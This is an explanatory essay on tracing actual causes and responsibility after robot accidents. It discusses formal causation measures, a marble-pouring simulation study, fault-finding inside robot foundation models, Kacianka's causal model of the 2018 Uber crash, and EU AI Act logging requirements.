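Suppose a delivery robot drives down a warehouse aisle at the proper speed, skids on a wet patch it couldn't have detected, and hits a shelf. Another robot is parked in a bay beside the aisle. If the parked robot had pulled out at the same moment, the delivery robot would have slid harmlessly into the bay. The delivery robot could have stayed where it was, but only by abandoning its task.

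We can treat the wet floor as another player whose move was to make the robot skid. For the numerical measures, we assume that each robot had one alternative, that both should have driven out, and that pulling out would have given the delivery robot five safe moves instead of four.

| Approach | Delivery robot | Parked robot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Yes | No |
| Passive strategic responsibility | Yes | Yes |
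| Combined responsibility | Yes | No |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022), equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Team plan in which the parked robot had to pull out | 0 | 1 |
| Feasible action-space reduction | 0 | 0.2 |

Combined responsibility worked well for the killers but gives the worst result here. It holds only the delivery robot responsible, even though that robot did its job, because it helped to produce the collision and could have avoided it by not working. The last two approaches clear the delivery robot, but only because someone specified beforehand what each robot should do. If the plan had not mentioned the bay, both robots would have completed their tasks. Alechina and colleagues' model could then explain the failure only by treating the delivery robot's step as one it was unwilling to perform. If the parked robot's prescribed move had been to stay, its value under the last approach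 would also be 0.

Unlike the entries in the table, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness accounts for how unlikely the skid was and what it would have cost to prevent the collision. Suppose the robots should have expected a skid with probability 0.01, abandoning the delivery would have cost 9, pulling out would have cost 1, and N is 10. The delivery robot then scores 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and the parked robot 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Both scores are low, as they should be for an accident that nobody had much reason to expect. The parked robot's score is nine times as high because it could have prevented the collision at a much lower cost.

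## Applying the analysis to real robots and their records

To compare the delivery robot that skidded with the robot parked beside it, we needed to know what each could have done, what each did, how the wet floor affected them, and what would have happened if the parked robot had pulled out. We can make up these facts in an invented example. After a real accident, an investigator has to get them from the robots' records and from a model that can rerun the accident with something changed.

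### What the investigator needs

| Missing item | Verdicts that become unavailable | What the investigator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The options the agent considered | Whether it believed it had a safer alternative, and so whether it was responsible or to blame | Trace the causal chain |
| The commands it sent | Which of its decisions contributed to the outcome | Describe the harm, and date it if a sensor recorded it |
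| The reactions it sensed | When the outcome became true, and which action was the primary cause | Sort the actions into certain causes, possible causes and non-causes |
| A model that the investigator can rerun | What would have happened otherwise | Work backwards through a complete log, given the axioms |

The options an agent considered may differ from the ones it had. A map would show an investigator that a detour existed, but only the robot's planning record would show whether the robot knew about it.

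A record of the reactions can be short. For example, one yes-or-no log entry for the check at I1 would have settled whether the move to I2 was a cause.

The model has to include the software, map and settings the robot had at the time. If the manufacturer has since updated the software, a rerun with the new version shows what a different robot would have done.

### Tracing spilled marbles to a container

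Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025), in *Robot pouring*, had all four items, because they worked in a physics simulator. A simulated robot arm poured marbles from one container into another, always with the same movement. They described each pour with five variables:

- **Fullness:** how full the source container was.
- **Relative capacity:** the target container's capacity compared with the source's.
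- **Relative diameter:** the width of the target's rim compared with the source's.
- **Relative volume:** the amount poured compared with the target's capacity.
- **Spillage:** true if even one marble missed.

The researchers ran 6,000 pours of marbles, randomizing the amounts, the target containers and the marbles' starting positions. Because the starting positions varied, the same settings could produce a spill on one pour and not on the next. An algorithm then inferred the causal graph by testing which variables depend on each other. In this graph, fullness and capacity determine relative volume, and spillage depends directly on volume, fullness and diameter. Neural networks trained on the same pours estimated the probability of a spill for any combination of values.

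To find the cause of a particular spill, Maldonado and colleagues used a version of Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic definition. No other variable lies between diameter and spillage, so the test for a rim of diameter d is simple:

P(spill | fullness, volume, d) > P(spill | fullness, volume, d′)

Both sides of the inequality use the actual fullness and volume. If the inequality holds, having diameter d rather than d′ was an actual cause of the spill. To suggest a correction, the program keeps the alternatives with a predicted risk below a threshold and picks the one closest to the actual value.

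In one pour, the source container was 91% full and the target could hold only 69% as much as the source. A wider target rim would hardly have helped, but the program predicted that filling the source to only 53% would cut the risk of a spill to about 0.2. In another pour, the target's rim was 0.98 times as wide as the source's, and about 60% of repeats spilled. The program predicted that widening the rim to 1.02 times the source's would also reduce the risk to about 0.2. In a third, most repeats with the original settings succeeded, so the robot only needed to try again.

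Maldonado and colleagues then ran 3,000 new pours, of which 1,216 spilled, and looked for alternatives with a predicted risk below 0.1. Multiplying the first two columns below gives the share of all spills that the suggestions avoided:

| Setting changed | Spills for which the program found an alternative | Success rate of the alternatives | Share of all spills avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 97.9% | 88.7% | 87% |
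| Fullness | 59% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Capacity | 2.7% | Not tested | – |

These are good results for corrections that change only one setting. But Maldonado and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,216 pours would have succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed. The third example shows that some would have, so we can't credit the whole 88.7% to the new diameter.

The program also leaves little margin for error, because it picks the closest acceptable value. The risk of a spill falls steeply as the relative diameter rises from 0.8 to 1.1, so a small mistake in measuring the rim could undo the correction. Maldonado and colleagues expect that a person would choose a noticeably wider container. The networks also underestimate the risk when the marbles take up much more room than the target has. A spill should then be practically certain, but the average predicted risk never exceeded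 0.88.

The test treats all spills with the same settings alike, because it doesn't use the marbles' positions and each repeat starts with new ones. It therefore shows how to make the next pour safer, but not whether a wider rim would have prevented a particular spill. A kitchen robot probably needs only the first answer. An investigator who wanted the second could save the marbles' starting positions and repeat the pour from there.

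Logs from real robots can also support this kind of analysis. Maldonado and colleagues describe work by Zibaei and Borth, who built causal models of drone failures from flight logs, checked Halpern and Pearl's conditions automatically, and compared the diagnoses with hand-labelled ones.

### A fault inside the robot's neural network

Five variables with plain meanings were enough to describe a pour. Robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, are much harder to describe because they have millions of internal components. After an accident, engineers want to know which components to repair.

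*From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) treats a robot's whole run as one structural causal model. The variables are the network's components at every time step, and the equations come from the network and a simulator of its surroundings. The simulator is essential because the robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes the camera's next image. A fault can therefore affect later decisions through the outside world. Ko then applies Halpern's 2015 definition of actual causation to ask which components caused the failure.

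Such a question has four parts: the components X to change, their new values x′, the components W to hold at their actual values, and the result Y to measure. Ko considers it well posed if it meets four conditions:

1. X may include components at any time step, since small errors can build up.
2. Some series of observations could really have produced x′.
3. The investigator searches for W afresh in each incident.
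4. Y is whether the failure still occurs by the end of the rerun, not just whether the next action changes.

Ko compares six families of interpretability methods, which researchers use to study what happens inside neural networks, and finds that none meets all four conditions.

A small simulated example shows why this matters. A robot starts 2 metres from a person, moving at 1 metre per second, and the run counts as a failure if it comes within 0.3 metres. Its acceleration is:

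a = −2h(1 − s) + g, where g = 4 × max(0, 1 − v)

The hazard signal h is 1 when the robot detects a person, and it should make the robot brake. The suppressor s blocks the braking while the robot has a task, and Ko sets s to 1 throughout. The drive g speeds the robot up whenever its speed v falls below 1.

| Change to the run | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Too close after 1.7 seconds |
| Switch s off for the first step | Too close 0.1 seconds later than before |
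| Switch s off throughout | Too close after 3.3 seconds |
| Switch s off throughout and hold g at 0 | The robot stays far enough away |

In the third row, the robot brakes to 0.5 metres per second but never stops, because at that speed the drive's acceleration of 2 cancels the braking. The drive is a backup, like Billy's rock, so we see the suppressor's effect only when we hold the drive at its actual value of 0. The suppressor is then an actual cause by Halpern's definition. Its degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the test changes one component and holds another fixed.

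A method that measures only the next action would wrongly suggest that repairing the suppressor is enough, since the robot starts to brake at once. But the successful test also has a weakness, because it requires the drive to stay idle while the robot slows down, which this drive never does. The earlier example of the assassin who poisons the coffee only if it contains an antidote has the same problem. Ko's second condition requires realistic values for the components we change, but not for those we hold fixed. Ko acknowledges that a verdict becomes weaker as the imagined run departs from what the network could do. It is more useful for engineers to know that they have to repair both the suppressor and the drive.

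Ko ran no tests on a real robot foundation model. The results of such tests would be hard to check because nobody knows in advance which components of a trained network are at fault. Ko suggests planting known faults in real networks and testing whether a method can find them.

### Repeating a run that involved chance

Ko handles randomness by including the random seed in the context, along with the robot's starting state and instruction. The seed is the number from which a computer generates all the "random" numbers in a run. Ko also assumes a deterministic simulator, so a repeat with the same seed goes exactly the same way unless the investigator changes something. If the investigator makes a change and the failure disappears, the change must be responsible for the difference.

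Fixing the random seed in a simulation determines every reaction in advance, much as Finzi and Lukasiewicz did with hidden variables. A real accident has no seed for the floor's friction or a bystander's movements, so the investigator has to choose values that reproduce the log. Several choices may fit the log equally well but lead to different conclusions about what would have happened otherwise.

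Keeping the seed also doesn't guarantee that each grip gets the same random number. Suppose the simulator draws one number for each grip, and the third number makes the left hand drop a jar. If the investigator removes an earlier grip, the grip on the jar gets the second number instead and the jar may stay in the hand, even though the earlier grip didn't affect it. One remedy is to tie each number to a particular grip, so that removing one grip doesn't change the numbers for the others. The modeller then has to decide whether a left-hand and a right-hand grip on the same jar share a number, which is the earlier choice between one hidden variable and two.

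It seems safer to repeat the run with many seeds that fit the log and report how often the change prevents the failure. Triantafyllou's group did something similar for the patient with sepsis. The repeats in the pouring study don't serve this purpose, because they used newly drawn marble positions and nobody checked whether those positions would have produced the original spill.

### How much computation the tests take

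Even with a perfect model, checking a single candidate under Halpern's definition is hard in the worst case. It requires finding a change that removes the outcome and showing that no smaller change would remove it. Finding every cause takes longer, because each variable that can influence the outcome may belong to the candidate cause, stay fixed at its actual value, or follow its equation. With n such variables there are 3ⁿ combinations, or about 4.8 million for 14 variables.

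Woydt and colleagues shorten the search by working backwards from the opposite of what happened, such as an unbroken bottle. They use the equations to list every combination of values compatible with that outcome. To test a candidate, the program looks in this list for an entry with the actual context and the actual values of the variables it holds fixed, so it doesn't have to try each alternative value in turn.

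To choose which sets of variables to test, the program starts from the outcome and repeatedly either keeps a variable or replaces it with its direct causes. Woydt and colleagues call the resulting network of sets a witness map. For the bottle, the search returns two causes, Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle.

Woydt and colleagues prove that their method finds every actual cause and nothing else. Earlier programs either returned one smallest cause, and only for true-or-false variables, or came without a guarantee. The single-cause programs are faster, and an engineer may need only one cause to begin a repair. But an investigator dividing responsibility among several agents could leave one out if the program misses a cause.

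The method handled all 390 random test models, which had between 3 and 15 true-or-false variables, and was typically more than ten times as fast as a brute-force search. With 16 variables, it ran out of memory on a computer with 32 gigabytes. Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations of values, so doubling the memory allows only about one more variable.

Fifteen variables are enough for the robot's trip through I1 and I2, but not for most real systems. Even Ko's example has three components and 50 time steps, or 150 values. Ko keeps the problem small by counting each component as one variable, however many of its time steps the investigator changes. In a real robot foundation model, the search for backups could involve millions of components, so Ko proposes shortlisting them first with faster, approximate methods.

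Woydt and colleagues leave nondeterministic models for future work, so an investigator has to fix the environment's reactions before using their program. If the log contains those reactions, the investigator can instead work backwards through it one action at a time, as in the procedure for achievement causes. This avoids searching through combinations, which is another reason to record how each action turned out.

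### Breaking the rules and causing the harm

To hold someone to account, an investigator also needs to know what each party was supposed to do. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, give an example from the film *Flight*. A pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before a flight, but the plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff had not replaced a worn part. The pilot might lose a licence for breaking the rules, while causing a fatal crash could lead to prison.

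Datta and colleagues study groups of computer programs that exchange messages. Each has a prescribed version and a version that actually ran, and a log records the steps they took. When something goes wrong, they look for the cause in two phases:

1. Find a minimal initial part of the log that guarantees the violation. It may stop at a different point for each program, but every possible run that contains it must go wrong.
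2. Replace steps in this part with dummy steps, which let a program continue but return arbitrary values. Keep a minimal set of real steps that still guarantees the violation.

In their main example, a user wants to log in to a server and asks three notaries whether the server's key is genuine. The user's program waits for all three answers and accepts the key if at least two confirm it. An attacker sends a false key, all three notaries confirm it, and the user sends the attacker a password. Two false answers are enough to mislead the user, so the third notary's answer matters only because the program is waiting for it. The second phase therefore finds three separate causes, each involving a different pair of notaries.

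The user's steps also belong to each cause, although the user did nothing wrong. Datta and colleagues suggest then removing parties whose actions were necessary for the violation but who don't deserve blame. Like Wright's three inquiries in liability cases, this separates the factual question from the question of wrongdoing.

On the robot's complete log, the first phase keeps the message and the moves to I1 and I2, the same three actions that Liu and Belle's definition gave. The second phase then removes the message because the robot still becomes vulnerable without it, so the result agrees with the achievement causes.

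Datta and colleagues prove that a violation always has at least one cause, provided that it shows up within a finite run and doesn't depend on the order of steps in programs that aren't communicating. But their proof applies only if the log determines whether the violation occurred. The robot's original log doesn't, because it lists only moves, and the same moves could have left the robot unharmed. No part of the log guarantees the harm, so the first phase returns nothing.

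One solution is to record the environment's reactions as if they were messages from another program. The environment would then be part of the cause, but we could remove it in the last step because it has no instructions to break. The investigator would also need the programs that the parties actually ran, and an attacker's program may be impossible to get.

### The Uber crash as a causal model

Kacianka's doctoral thesis, *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Munich, 2022), puts people and companies into the same structural causal model as the machine. The possible values of a person's variable represent that person's power, and a subset of those values, called the person's "commitment", represents what the person is supposed to do. In Kacianka's terms, someone who causes harm while keeping to this commitment is responsible for the harm but not to blame.

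The main case is the 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The model has variables for Uber's code, Volvo's code, the driving software, the emergency brake, the safety driver, the pedestrian, the car's path and the collision. Kacianka reaches these verdicts:

| Party | Was it a cause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo | No | Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency brake |
| Pedestrian | No | Kacianka assumes she had no reasonable alternative |
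| Safety driver | Yes, if the driver could steer or brake | The driver was distracted by a phone |
| Uber | Yes | Its software didn't detect the pedestrian reliably, and it had disabled the brake |

Under the model's equations, changing Volvo's code makes no difference to the collision as long as Uber's setting disables the brake. But this result depends on which versions of the code the model allows. If Volvo could have built a brake that Uber was unable to switch off, and the model included that option, Volvo's design would pass the but-for test.

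The model doesn't rule out the pedestrian as a cause. Her variable can take other values, and the car would have missed her if she had walked in a different direction. Kacianka excludes her because she had only one of the three lanes left to cross and could reasonably assume that the car would detect her. That is a good reason not to blame her, but her movement can still be a cause. It would be clearer to count it as one and then explain why she isn't responsible.

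The verdict on the safety driver shows that a system's design can affect who is accountable. If a car has no steering wheel or other controls, the person inside is a passenger, and the model contains no path from their decisions to the collision. Software can check for such paths even in fairly large models, so a manufacturer could establish before selling the car that its passengers can't be accountable for how it drives.

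To find out who is accountable, Kacianka compares the model with several published definitions of accountability. Hall and colleagues consider agents accountable if they expect that someone may evaluate their conduct. By this definition, Uber is accountable if the driver had no influence on the car, but accountability is ambiguous if the driver could intervene. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg's definition requires a principal who can demand an explanation from the agent and punish a failure to give one. The model contains no such principal, so Kacianka suggests adding "society".

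Kacianka's method also requires checking for real reporting duties and sanctions, since adding a variable doesn't create anyone who can demand answers. There was little information about these duties or sanctions in this case, partly because Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

Kacianka also argues that a causal model can justify recording less. If designers want to know only how Uber's code affects the car's path, they may not need to store the brake's camera data, and leaving it out would help protect people's privacy. This argument uses a statistical method for estimating effects across many trips. But an investigator of a single crash needs to know what the sensors detected on that trip. Without that data, the investigator can't work out whether the emergency brake would have stopped the car if Uber had left it on.

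### What the law requires robots to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. At the end of 2026, this duty is not yet in effect, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed it. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the obligations for systems that count as high-risk because of what people use them for now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028.

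Even then, many robots won't come directly under Article 12. The new regulation moves machinery to a part of the AI Act that leaves the details to sector-specific rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations. Machinery law will therefore determine whether a factory robot has to keep a log. Ko cites the AI Act's duty to investigate serious incidents as a reason to look for faults inside robots, but that reason may no longer apply to machinery.

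The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience don't qualify. A route planner that the manufacturer sells to save time might therefore fall outside the definition, even though the planner sent our robot through I1 and I2.

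Where Article 12 does apply, a good event log could contain the robot's commands and the reactions it sensed, with their times, which would be enough to trace the causal chain. But the article doesn't specifically require a robot to record the options it considered, or its manufacturer to keep a version of the system that an investigator can rerun. So an investigator could have the required log and still be unable to work out whether another route would have been safer.
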